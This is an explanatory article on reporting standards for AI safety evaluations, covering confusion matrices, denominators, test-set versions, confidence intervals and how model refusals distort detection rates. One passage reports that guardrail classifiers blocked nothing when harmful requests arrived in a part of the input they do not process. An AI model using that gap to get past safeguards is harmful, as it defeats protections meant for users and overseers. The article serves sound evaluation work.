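# What an AI safety evaluation report must disclose: test population, denominators, system version and operating threshold

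## What a safety evaluation report is and how its rates are calculated

An AI safety evaluation report gives the results of tests of how often an AI system, or a safeguard around it, behaved as it should on a set of test cases. AI developers publish these reports when they release a model and call them "system cards", "model cards" or "safety cards"; "model report" is a general term for all three. Recent examples are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also write reports on other organisations' models.

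A model's developer is usually the first to act on its own report. Anthropic, for example, judged that Opus 5.5 had capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, and released it with the biological safeguards already used on two earlier models. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, lists readers outside the company: policymakers, regulators, the AI industry and individual consumers, who use the results to assess risks, compare systems and decide whether to deploy them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, argue that governments and other outsiders need this evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. The stakes are highest when a developer lets anyone download a model, since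 it often cannot reverse that decision. Members of the public also read these reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through an OpenAI system card for his newsletter subscribers.

These readers need different things from the same test, and a percentage that is enough for one reader's decision can be nearly useless for another's. According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA, the French government's evaluation institute, advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. Readers would do well to ask the same questions.

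### Where the format comes from

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the name and basic format of the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They proposed that every released machine-learning model should come with a record of one or two pages. Their template includes the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones, the datasets used in testing and the reason for choosing them, and any decision threshold and why the developers set it there. Their main worry was that models worked worse for some groups of people than for others, so they wanted results broken down by group.

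Mitchell and colleagues used a program that scores online comments for toxicity as one of their two worked examples. They put results for its first and fifth versions on the same model card. The first version had performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth gave more even results. They concluded that developers should update the card with each release.

Medicine went through something similar earlier. CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist of what researchers must include when they report a randomised trial. The current edition, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items, including how many participants the researchers assigned to each group and how many they counted in the analysis. STARD, from 2003, is a similar checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. It is closer to what AI safety evaluations need,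 because a diagnostic test sorts people into those who probably have a disease and those who probably do not, much as a safety filter sorts requests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) asks researchers to report how they found their patients, what cut-off counted as a positive result, whether they fixed that cut-off in advance, and a full table of test results against the patients' true condition. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends the checklist to diagnostic tests built on AI.

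Such checklists probably help somewhat. Evaluations of the first STARD list found that papers reported 1.4 more items on average after it appeared, a gain that Bossuyt and colleagues themselves call small. The results for CONSORT look better. In a review covering 16,604 trials, journals that endorsed the checklist published more complete reports on 25 of 27 items. But those journals may have been more careful to begin with, and Hopewell and colleagues concede that nobody can prove the checklist caused the difference.

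### Four kinds of result

A single model report can contain several kinds of result, and a percentage means something different in each.

- A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is the share that the model gets right. When the tasks concern weapons or hacking, a high score is a warning.
- A refusal or misuse test sends the model requests that it should decline, including "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get round its safety training), and often harmless requests that it should answer. Anthropic gives both sides for Opus 5.5: the model rarely refused benign requests, but it gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly on questions about illegal substances.
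- A safeguard classifier test examines a separate program, which scores requests or answers for harm and blocks or flags those that score high enough. The main model may behave exactly as before while this program gets better or worse.
- An agent test gives the model tools and a task that takes many steps, and the testers look at what it does along the way. One common question is whether it obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, an attack called prompt injection.

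It is usually wrong to apply a number from one of these kinds to another. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, working as an agent, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it compared. It ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so the result is the refusal rate of the model alone, not of the product that customers use.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also lists propensity evaluations and human uplift studies. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and human uplift studies measure whether people do a task better with the AI than with another tool, such as an internet search. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions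 in AI evaluations*, the network's members agree that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately.

### An invented test of a safeguard classifier

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a safeguard classifier, because every request has one right outcome. In a hypothetical test, the testers collect 2,000 requests: 400 harmful, which the classifier should block, and 1,600 benign, which it should let through. The classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1 and blocks every request that scores at or above a threshold of 0.80. It blocks 372 of the harmful requests and 12 of the benign ones.

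| | Blocked (0.80 or above) | Let through (below 0.80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 372 | 28 | 400 |
| Benign requests | 12 | 1,588 | 1,600 |
| Total | 384 | 1,616 | 2,000 |

The four inner cells form a confusion matrix. A "positive" is a case the test is looking for, here a harmful request. The 372 harmful requests the system blocked are true positives, and the 28 it allowed are false negatives. The 12 benign requests it blocked are false positives, and the 1,588 it allowed are true negatives.

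Three rates follow from the table:

- Detection rate = harmful requests blocked ÷ all harmful requests = 372 ÷ 400 = 93%
- False-positive rate = benign requests blocked ÷ all benign requests = 12 ÷ 1,600 = 0.75%
- Accuracy = all correct outcomes ÷ all requests = (372 + 1,588) ÷ 2,000 = 98%

The number under each division sign is the denominator, and it changes from line to line. Other fields use other names for the same quantities. The detection rate is also the true-positive rate, or recall, and doctors call it sensitivity. Their specificity is the share of benign cases let through, here 99.25%, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate. (Precision, the share of blocked requests that are really harmful, has the 384 blocked requests as its denominator, and it depends heavily on how common harmful requests are.)

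Accuracy looks like a summary of the other two rates, and in a sense it is one. Harmful requests make up a fifth of this test and benign requests four fifths, so:

0.2 × 93% + 0.8 × 99.25% = 18.6% + 79.4% = 98%

The benign requests carry four times the weight of the harmful ones because the testers chose to collect 1,600 benign requests and 400 harmful ones, not because of anything about the classifier.

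### What "98% accurate" leaves out

Suppose the developer of the invented classifier publishes only the 98% figure. A reader can work out that 2% of the outcomes were wrong and, if the size of the test is also given, that there were 40 errors, but can't tell which errors they were. A classifier that missed 40 of the 400 harmful requests and blocked no benign ones would score 98%, with a detection rate of 90%. A classifier that caught all 400 harmful requests but wrongly blocked 40 benign ones would also score 98%, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Someone guarding against help with a biological weapon would want the second, while a company whose customers ask ordinary chemistry questions might well prefer the first.

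Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about surveillance. The people running a camera system care most that it misses nobody, while the people being filmed care about false alarms. They recommend reporting all the error rates that can be calculated from the table and explaining which ones the developers prioritized. Anthropic describes a choice of this kind, which a single accuracy figure would not show, for the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5. It accepted a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false-positive rate.

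The network's members also agree that headline findings should be easy for policymakers to understand, which makes a single figure like "98% accurate" appealing. They add that the report should still include technical detail, and for the invented classifier the missing detail consists of five disclosures.

The reader needs to know the test population, meaning which requests the testers used and what wider class those requests represent. Blunt requests in English are probably easier to catch than disguised ones in another language. The reader also needs the denominators, since 49 correct outcomes out of 50 and 1,960 out of 2,000 both give 98%, but the smaller test is much weaker evidence. Finally, the reader needs to know the system version, meaning which classifier the testers ran and the model and settings they used with it.

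The fourth disclosure is the operating point, which is the detection rate and false-positive rate at a given threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the invented classifier has a detection rate of 93% and a false-positive rate of 0.75%. If the developer lowered the threshold to 0.60, the classifier would also block anything that scores between 0.60 and 0.80, so neither rate could fall and both would probably rise. The last disclosure is a list of repeat triggers, which are changes that make the published figure invalid until someone reruns the test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI evaluations, gives as examples substantial further training of the model, changes to the system's components and changes in where people use it.

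A classifier's detection rate can depend on the requests it receives as well as on the classifier itself. Medical tests vary in the same way. Bossuyt and colleagues treat it as well established that sensitivity and specificity are "not fixed test properties" and that they shift with how patients present and which tests the patients have already had. Similarly, if a developer installed the invented classifier behind an older filter, the only harmful requests it would receive are those the filter had missed, which are likely to be harder to detect. Its detection rate could then fall well below 93% without any change to the classifier.

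### A full report of a poor test

A developer could make all five disclosures and still have run a bad test. For example, the developer might disclose that the invented test's 400 harmful requests came from the same collection used to train the classifier. The reporting would be faultless, but the 93% would mostly reflect the classifier's ability to recognise requests it was trained on.

People who write reporting standards distinguish the quality of a report from the quality of the work it describes. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, not that of the evaluation, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using CONSORT to grade the quality of trials. Staufer and colleagues followed the same rule when they scored 20 evaluation reports. They gave a report full marks for the item on review if its authors admitted that nobody had reviewed the work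 and justified the lack of review.

Disclosing a test's flaws seems more useful to readers than omitting them. Readers who learn that nobody checked the work, or that the test cases came from the training data, can discount the result accordingly. Without that information they have to guess, and they can't tell a careful test with a thin report from a careless test. The statistician Douglas Altman wrote in 1996 that "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done", a line that opens the current CONSORT statement.

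Disclosure also depends on honest authors. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and a checklist would not have stopped a company from entering false numbers. Mitchell and colleagues thought model cards were unlikely to become standardised enough soon to prevent misleading results, deliberate or not, and recommended outside audits as well.

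## The test population: which cases were used and how far they generalise

The hypothetical classifier's 93% detection rate was measured on 400 requests, and how far it generalises to other requests depends on how the testers obtained those 400.

### What fixes a population

Suppose the developer of the invented classifier described its test like this:

| | Harmful requests (400) | Benign requests (1,600) |
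|---|---|---|
| Source and date | Contractors wrote them in March 2026 | 1,200 from customer traffic in one week of March 2026; 400 that chemistry teachers and novelists wrote to be difficult |
| Inclusion rule | Asks for practical help with a chemical or biological weapon | Does not ask for such help |
| Categories and language | 200 chemical, 200 biological; English | Traffic on any topic; difficult requests on toxicology, pest control and fiction; English |
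| Item format | One typed message | One typed message |
| Number used, out of number available | 400 of 600 | 1,200 of 50,000; 400 of 400 |
| Choice of subset | 40 of 60 templates at random, with all ten wordings of each | Random draw from traffic; every difficult request |
| Labels | Two chemists and two biologists, with a fifth expert for disagreements | The writers' own labels for difficult requests; no check on traffic |
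| Version | 1.0, with a hash of the file | 1.0, with a hash of the file |

The two columns differ in most rows, and each rate is based on only one of them, so a single description of "the dataset" would not be enough.

STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) asks for several of these fields. If testers used only part of a test, the report should give the original number of items and how they chose the subset, because selecting unusually hard items changes what a score means. It should also give the answer format, any departure from the test designer's method, and the qualifications and affiliation of whoever wrote the answer key. For full credit, it should cover whether anyone checked the key and how the testers handled ambiguous questions. In one of STREAM's example answers, two microbiologists write the grading rubric, two others check it, and the testers drop five questions on which the experts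 disagreed.

Categories and languages matter because an average can hide a failure in one of them. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper on content moderation at online platforms, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) tie every error rate to a narrow "declared slice" of a platform's decisions, such as those one version of its model made under a single policy, in one language and one country, during a set period. They argue that results do not carry over from one slice to another, and that a pooled figure limits only the average across slices, not the rate in any one slice. If 40 of the invented test's harmful requests had been in Korean and 360 in English, a system that detected all the English requests but only 30% of the Korean ones would still have an overall detection rate of 93%.

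A version number identifies a test set only if its keeper never edits the file without changing the number. A hash is stricter because it is a short string that software calculates from the whole file, so changing even one character changes the string. In *BioFirewall*, a preprint about a program that screens genome-editing plans, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) publish hashes for their data files and analysis plans. They acknowledge that a hash proves only that a file is unchanged, not that they wrote the plan before they saw the results.

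Labels for benign cases often get less care than labels for harmful ones. In the invented test, the testers assumed that the customer traffic was harmless without checking it, so one or two of the 12 "false positives" might really be correct blocks. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues had the same problem when they tested whether their program flags genes that can cause tumours when new DNA lands in them. Their comparison group was 12,774 genes with no record of causing tumours this way, but they point out that for some of these genes, no experiment in the collection could have produced a record.

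### Ordinary and deliberately difficult benign requests

Suppose that 10 of the 12 wrongly blocked requests came from the 400 difficult ones and only 2 from the 1,200 in ordinary traffic. The false-positive rates are then:

- Difficult requests = 10 ÷ 400 = 2.5%
- Ordinary traffic = 2 ÷ 1,200 = 0.17%
- Both together = 12 ÷ 1,600 = 0.75%

The classifier and threshold are the same throughout, but one rate is 15 times the other. Testers write difficult benign requests to share words and topics with harmful ones (for example, asking which household cleaners are dangerous to mix or how a poisoner in a novel might be caught), so many of these requests score close to the threshold. Most ordinary requests have nothing to do with poisons and score near zero.

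The 0.75% figure, like the 98% accuracy figure, depends on the mix of requests the testers chose, and it is not the rate for either group. With equal numbers of ordinary and difficult requests, it would have been 1.33%. A company that expects a million ordinary requests would predict 7,500 wrongful blocks from the combined rate, but only about 1,700 from the rate for ordinary requests. A service for toxicologists would probably see a rate closer to 2.5%.

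Testing on ordinary benign traffic shows what customers will experience, while testing on difficult benign requests produces enough errors for developers to study. A report should give separate error rates for these two kinds of request, and also for blunt and disguised harmful requests.

### When the format or the set changes

The answer format of a test can change its finding. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% in a single-select format, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio then published its recommended multiple-response format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say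 about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that both models had reached the ceiling of the easier format, which hid a nine-point improvement.

The format may not explain the whole difference, since OpenAI used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. OpenAI did state its format, and it could not have flagged the departure from SecureBio's recommendation because SecureBio had not yet published it. But a reader who saw only "59% and 59%" would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. Differences in format can also distort comparisons between models and people. When Reed and colleagues compared human experts' scores with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had to warn readers that the experts had taken the harder format and the model the easier one.

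A benchmark's questions can also change while its name stays the same. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. A notice of 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a second version a month later, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems, or 147 of the original 350. Epoch AI corrected 135 of these and removed 12. Tier 4, the hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43.

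A FrontierMath score therefore means little without a version number. Epoch AI has kept the first version on a separate page, so readers can look up which problems an old score covers, provided the report names the version. (OpenAI supports the project financially or otherwise, according to Epoch AI's notice, and an OpenAI report that uses FrontierMath should mention this under the source of the cases.)

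OpenAI has audited two coding benchmarks that it once recommended. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects, which OpenAI and a team of engineers selected in 2024 from the 1,699 they reviewed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that reject correct solutions.

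That 59.4% is 82 of the 138 hardest tasks, or 16.4% of all 500 if the other 362 are sound. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The flawed tests lowered scores and the leaked solutions raised them, and nobody can work out the size of either effect from the published percentage.

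OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and the best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that set too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives two counts of broken tasks: 200 (27.4%) from a review by AI agents with a researcher's final judgement, and 249 (34.1%) from a review by experienced engineers. Some tasks were too strict, while others let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

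These are coding benchmarks, but OpenAI uses such scores in safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. If a report gives the version of the test set and the result on every item, rather than only a percentage, later readers can remove the faulty items and recalculate the score without waiting for someone to rerun the test.

### What the number of cases supports

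Even a flawless test set is only a sample of the requests a system will receive. A confidence interval shows how far the true rate might plausibly be from the measured rate because of that sampling. If the test were repeated 100 times with new samples, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval works well for rates, including very low and very high ones. If p is the measured rate, n the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

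[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the invented classifier this gives:

- Detection rate: 372 of 400 = 93%, interval 90.1% to 95.1%
- False-positive rate: 12 of 1,600 = 0.75%, interval 0.43% to 1.31%

The measured false-positive rate is below 1%, but the developer has too little evidence to claim that the true rate is also below 1%. The interval for the detection rate is wider in percentage points, partly because the test included only a quarter as many harmful requests as benign ones. Halving either interval would take roughly four times as many cases.

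A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. If every harmful request in the test is in English, the range of 90.1% to 95.1% applies only to English requests, and testing more of them would not show how the system handles Korean ones.

### When a test finds no errors

A clean result needs an upper bound. Suppose the true error rate is r. The chance that n independent cases produce no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

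(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent cases, all without error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 288 | 1.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

Mahaboob Ali and colleagues use this calculation for BioFirewall, their own program, which reads a plan for editing a genome and allows it, flags it for review or refuses it. They gave it 288 plans of the kind a legitimate researcher might submit, and it refused none of them. If the plans are independent, the upper bound on the wrongful refusal rate is 1.03%, just above their 1% target.

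But the authors generated all 288 plans from three templates. One template accounts for 280 plans, which each switch off a single gene and differ only in the gene's name. Another seven delete long stretches of DNA and differ only in the length of the deletion, and the last is a plan for a mouse with a genetic disease. If the templates are the real units, n is 3 and the upper bound is 63.2%, which rules out very little. The authors publish both figures and claim no guarantee for real use.

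The 63.2% is arguably too harsh, because BioFirewall looks up what researchers know about each gene, including any role in cancer, so a new gene name does test something. But the plans do not test free-text wording. The authors found two ways wording could trigger a wrongful refusal, neither of which appeared in the 288 plans, and have since fixed both. An interval that treated the 288 plans as independent would not have revealed this problem.

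### Cases that resemble one another

Most test sets contain between three and 288 independent cases. In the invented test, the contractors wrote ten wordings of each of 40 templates. If the classifier catches one wording, it will probably catch the others, so the tenth wording adds less information than a new template would.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation. At 0, two wordings of one template are no more alike in outcome than any two requests; at 1, all ten wordings succeed or fail together. The design effect is the factor by which the resemblance inflates the variance of the result. With m cases in each group and a correlation of ρ:

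- Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8
- Effective number of cases = 400 ÷ 2.8 = about 143

With a correlation of 0.2, the 400 harmful requests provide as much information as about 143 independent ones, so the 95% interval for the detection rate widens from 90.1–95.1% to about 87.6–96.2%. With a correlation of 1, the design effect would be 10 and the effective sample size would be only 40.

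The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption here, but testers can avoid assuming one by using a cluster bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws whole groups of similar cases at random, recalculates the rate each time and takes the interval from the spread of the results. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues used it in a test on protein sequences, many of which belong to the same families. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 of 482 toxin-like sequences, or 76%. A Wilson interval that treated the sequences as independent would run from about 72% to 80%, while the cluster bootstrap gave 64% to 85%.

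A reader cannot make either correction without knowing how the cases are grouped, so the report should give the number of templates, source documents or families as well as the number of cases.

### Different cases and repeated runs

The invented classifier gives a request the same score every time, but a language model often answers the same question differently on another attempt. Its results therefore vary with both the questions the testers choose and the answers the model happens to give.

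*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them. Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes only from variation in the model's answers, while uncertainty about generalised accuracy also comes from the choice of questions, so its interval is wider. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly in general.

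If testers put n questions to a model and run each one k times, the uncertainty in generalised accuracy has two parts:

Variance of the average = between-question variance ÷ n + within-question variance ÷ (n × k)

Running each prompt more times reduces only the sampling error that comes from a model answering the same prompt differently. For example, suppose two models each refuse 90% of the time on 100 harmful prompts, with five runs per prompt. Model A always refuses the same 90 prompts and always complies with the other 10. Its standard error is 3 percentage points, and 50 runs would not reduce it. Model B has a 90% chance of refusing each prompt on any run, and its standard error after five runs is 1.3 points. Treating the 500 answers as independent cases would give the right confidence interval for model B but a far too narrow one for model A.

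The two models also pose different risks. An attacker who sends each prompt five times will get at least one harmful answer on 10% of prompts with model A, but on 41% with model B (1 − 0.9⁵). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the related argument that developers can fix an AI agent's failures when they always occur on the same tasks, but not when they occur on different tasks each time. The Princeton researchers ran every task five times in their own work, and asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in its draft guidance on benchmarks instead of an optional setting.

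NIST found a similar contrast in real results. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on a test of whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, their performance varied less from run to run but more from question to question. Keller and colleagues estimate both kinds of variation with a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that also gives each question a difficulty score. Across 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method often produced narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

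A report on a language model should give the number of questions and the number of runs per question separately, and state which kind of accuracy its uncertainty interval describes. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues called each language model only once per sequence, and acknowledge that they therefore could not measure variation between runs.

### Whether to require a minimum number of cases

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state the number of items but set no minimum. One argument for a minimum is that a false figure is harder to detect in a small sample. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a rate to an auditor over 12 rounds. The auditor objects only when the reported rate differs from the true one by more than sampling error could explain, plus any tolerance the regulator allows.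 At a reported rate of 40%, sampling error alone allows a gap of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and nearly 10 points with 100. A company could therefore overstate its rate by 5 points and avoid an objection by reporting on fewer cases.

Burnat and Davidson test a minimum of 500 cases, with the auditor flagging any report that uses fewer, whatever figure it gives. With 500 cases, sampling error allows a gap of about 4.3 points, so the auditor would catch a 5-point overstatement if the regulator allowed little extra tolerance. The experiment is synthetic and uses no data from real companies. Burnat and Davidson present the minimum as a proposal for their benchmark, not as an existing rule.

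The objection to requiring a minimum number of cases is that some honest testers have only a few. Reed and colleagues record that Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge. Expert questions like these are slow and expensive to write, and some things worth testing, such as the serious attacks already made on a particular product, may number only a few dozen. A score near 50% on 33 questions is a poor estimate, with an interval of roughly 34% to 66%. But a model that got 32 of the 33 right would have an interval of about 85% to 99.5%, and a developer whose alarm level was 60% could act on that result without more questions.

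A company that tests its filter on all 60 known attacks knows how often the filter stops those attacks, apart from variation between runs, so a minimum sample size would add nothing. It knows much less about how the filter will handle future attacks, because the known attacks are not a random sample of them.

A fixed minimum number of cases is also easy to meet without learning anything. BioFirewall's 288 plans would meet a minimum of 250, and adding 212 more gene names to the same template would have met a minimum of 500. Any minimum would have to count independent units.

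It would probably be better for the required number of cases to depend on the claim. To claim with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 1%, a developer needs at least 299 independent benign cases with no errors. For a claim of below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. A developer with 33 cases could still publish its result, but it could not claim a false-positive rate below 1%, because even with no errors the 95% upper bound would be 8.7%. Showing that a rate has changed between two versions requires a separate calculation and often more cases.

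## Separate counts for harmful and benign cases

The invented classifier's 98% accuracy has a narrow confidence interval, 97.3% to 98.5%, but even a precise accuracy figure does not show how many errors were missed harmful requests and how many were wrongly blocked benign ones.

### Three systems with the same accuracy

The table compares the original classifier (A) with the two hypothetical ones that also scored 98%, one that caught every harmful request (B) and one that blocked no benign ones (C). In the last two columns, each system's detection rate and false-positive rate stay the same and only the mix of requests changes.

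| System | Harmful requests blocked | Benign requests blocked | Accuracy on the test | Accuracy if half are harmful | Accuracy if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 372 of 400 | 12 of 1,600 | 98% | 96.1% | 99.2% |
| B | 400 of 400 | 40 of 1,600 | 98% | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| C | 360 of 400 | 0 of 1,600 | 98% | 95.0% | 99.99% |

The three systems tie only because a fifth of the requests in this test are harmful. B would lead if half were harmful, and C would lead if one in 1,000 were. At one in 1,000, a filter that blocks nothing would score 99.9%, higher than A or B.

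A report should give a numerator and a denominator for each class (372 of 400 harmful requests blocked, 12 of 1,600 benign requests blocked) and never a pooled percentage alone. Anyone can then use those four numbers to calculate the accuracy for any mix of harmful and benign requests.

### Why a block rate on harmful requests is not enough

Some reports give counts for harmful requests but omit those for benign ones. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested safeguard classifiers ("guardrails") in front of several models. On 100 plainly worded harmful requests, WildGuard blocked all 100 and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. WildGuard did worse on benign requests, blocking about 78% of deliberately difficult ones and about 13% of ordinary ones, compared with about 10% and 1% for Llama Guard 3. The benign figures come from a test with a single model, and Zhang and colleagues do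 not claim that the exact rates would hold elsewhere.

Results on benign requests can also show why a safeguard failed. When the same harmful requests and 200 benign ones arrived in a part of the input that these two classifiers do not process, both classifiers blocked 0 of 100 harmful requests and 0 of 200 benign requests. The requests had never reached the classifiers, although the harmful count alone would suggest that the classifiers were bad at recognising harm. Retraining them or lowering their thresholds would have changed nothing. The developer would need a classifier that covers the whole input.

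A reader also needs the baseline result without a safeguard. One model refused most of the harmful requests on its own, and only 6% succeeded without a safeguard. With either of the two classifiers, 4% succeeded, although neither classifier blocked anything. A second model was much more compliant, and 60% of the harmful requests succeeded without a safeguard. With the two classifiers, 59% and 61% succeeded. Unlike those two, a third classifier processes that part of the input, and it reduced the second model's rate to 2%.

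Since both the classifier and the model can refuse, their refusals need separate counts. In another test, one protected system refused all 100 harmful requests and a second refused 91. The classifier produced 99 of the first system's refusals and none of the second's. Testers can usually work out this split by searching the stored responses for the fixed message the classifier returns when it blocks a request. Readers still need the baseline to judge how much harm the classifier prevented, because the model might have refused many of the same requests anyway.

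### Scheduled, answered and scored cases

A denominator can shrink between the plan and the published rate. Scheduled cases are those the testers planned to run, answered cases are those that got a usable answer from the system, and scored cases are those counted in the published rate. In the invented test, all three counts are 400 for harmful cases and 1,600 for benign cases.

Suppose instead that 30 of the 400 harmful requests had timed out, and that the classifier had blocked 344 of the other 370. The detection rate over answered cases would still be 93%, but nobody would know how the classifier would have handled the missing 30. The testers can still calculate the two extremes:

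- Worst case, all 30 let through: 344 ÷ 400 = 86%
- Best case, all 30 blocked: (344 + 30) ÷ 400 = 93.5%

The two extremes always differ by the share of scheduled cases that have no answer, here 7.5 percentage points. For benign requests the extremes are reversed, because the best case is that the classifier would have let all the missing ones through.

These bounds can be very wide. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues, who built BioFirewall, also asked five language models to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous, using 100 toxin-like and 100 benign sequences. They recorded four outcomes separately: a refusal, a missing call (no response captured), a technical failure and a scored answer. The table shows three of the models, with the numbers of flagged sequences calculated from their published rates.

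| Model | Toxin-like sequences flagged, of those answered | Possible range over all 100 | Benign sequences flagged, of those answered | Possible range over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 29 (38%) | 11% to 82% | 0 of 82 (0%) | 0% to 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 (5%) | 2% to 59% | 0 of 63 (0%) | 0% to 37% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 54 of 69 (78%) | 54% to 85% | 12 of 66 (18%) | 12% to 46% |

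Opus's 38% detection rate covers only the 29 toxin-like sequences it did not refuse. Those are unlikely to be typical, since it refused 71% of the toxin-like sequences and only 18% of the benign ones. Counting refusals as hazard warnings gives a detection rate of 82% and a false-positive rate of 18%, while counting them as letting the sequence through gives 11% and 0%. Reporting 82% detection with 0% false positives would require counting refusals as warnings for toxin-like sequences but not for benign ones.

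Mahaboob Ali and colleagues point out that models tend to refuse when a sequence is hazardous, but a refusal does not show that the model examined the sequence. The better rule for counting refusals probably depends on the software around the model. A refusal works as a block if the laboratory's ordering system halts whenever the model declines to answer, but as a miss if the order goes ahead.

The gaps in DeepSeek's results have a different cause. All 65 were missing calls, so counting them as hazard warnings would credit the model with answers that nobody received. Its 12 false positives are 18% of the benign sequences it answered and 12% of all the benign sequences scheduled. The combined count of 135 answered out of 200 does not show that DeepSeek answered nearly equal shares of the two classes. Because it did, its rates over answered cases are probably less distorted than those for Opus.

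On a larger set of 844 sequences, counting refusals as warnings made an even bigger difference, raising Sonnet's detection rate from 2% to 83% and its false-positive rate from 0% to 38%. Claude Haiku 4.5 let through all 482 toxin-like sequences. Its one false positive was a benign sequence that it rejected because it mistook two valid letters for invalid codes. That looks more like a technical failure than a judgement about hazard, but the rule the researchers had fixed in advance counted it as a warning.

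### How each denominator arose

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) proposes that testers fix the conditions for scoring a case before they see any results. They should then report rates over both the scored cases and all the scheduled ones, and list unscored cases as a separate outcome. Testers who exclude cases after seeing the results can remove failures without anyone noticing.

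Zhu and Chang applied the rule in a simulation. They planted faults in 24 parts of a decision-making program and checked whether the faults were detectable at three levels of demand, which gave 72 combinations. The program hardly used some of its parts at some levels of demand, so a fault there would have left no trace. Seventeen combinations had too little data for a comparison and another dropped out later, which left 54. Reporting the 18 excluded combinations as "no fault found" would have presented missing evidence as a good result.

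They also ran the program without faults and found no false detections. Their safety claim uses the 20 distinct parts as its denominator rather than the 54 overlapping combinations, so the upper bound on the false-detection rate is 13.9% instead of 5.4%.

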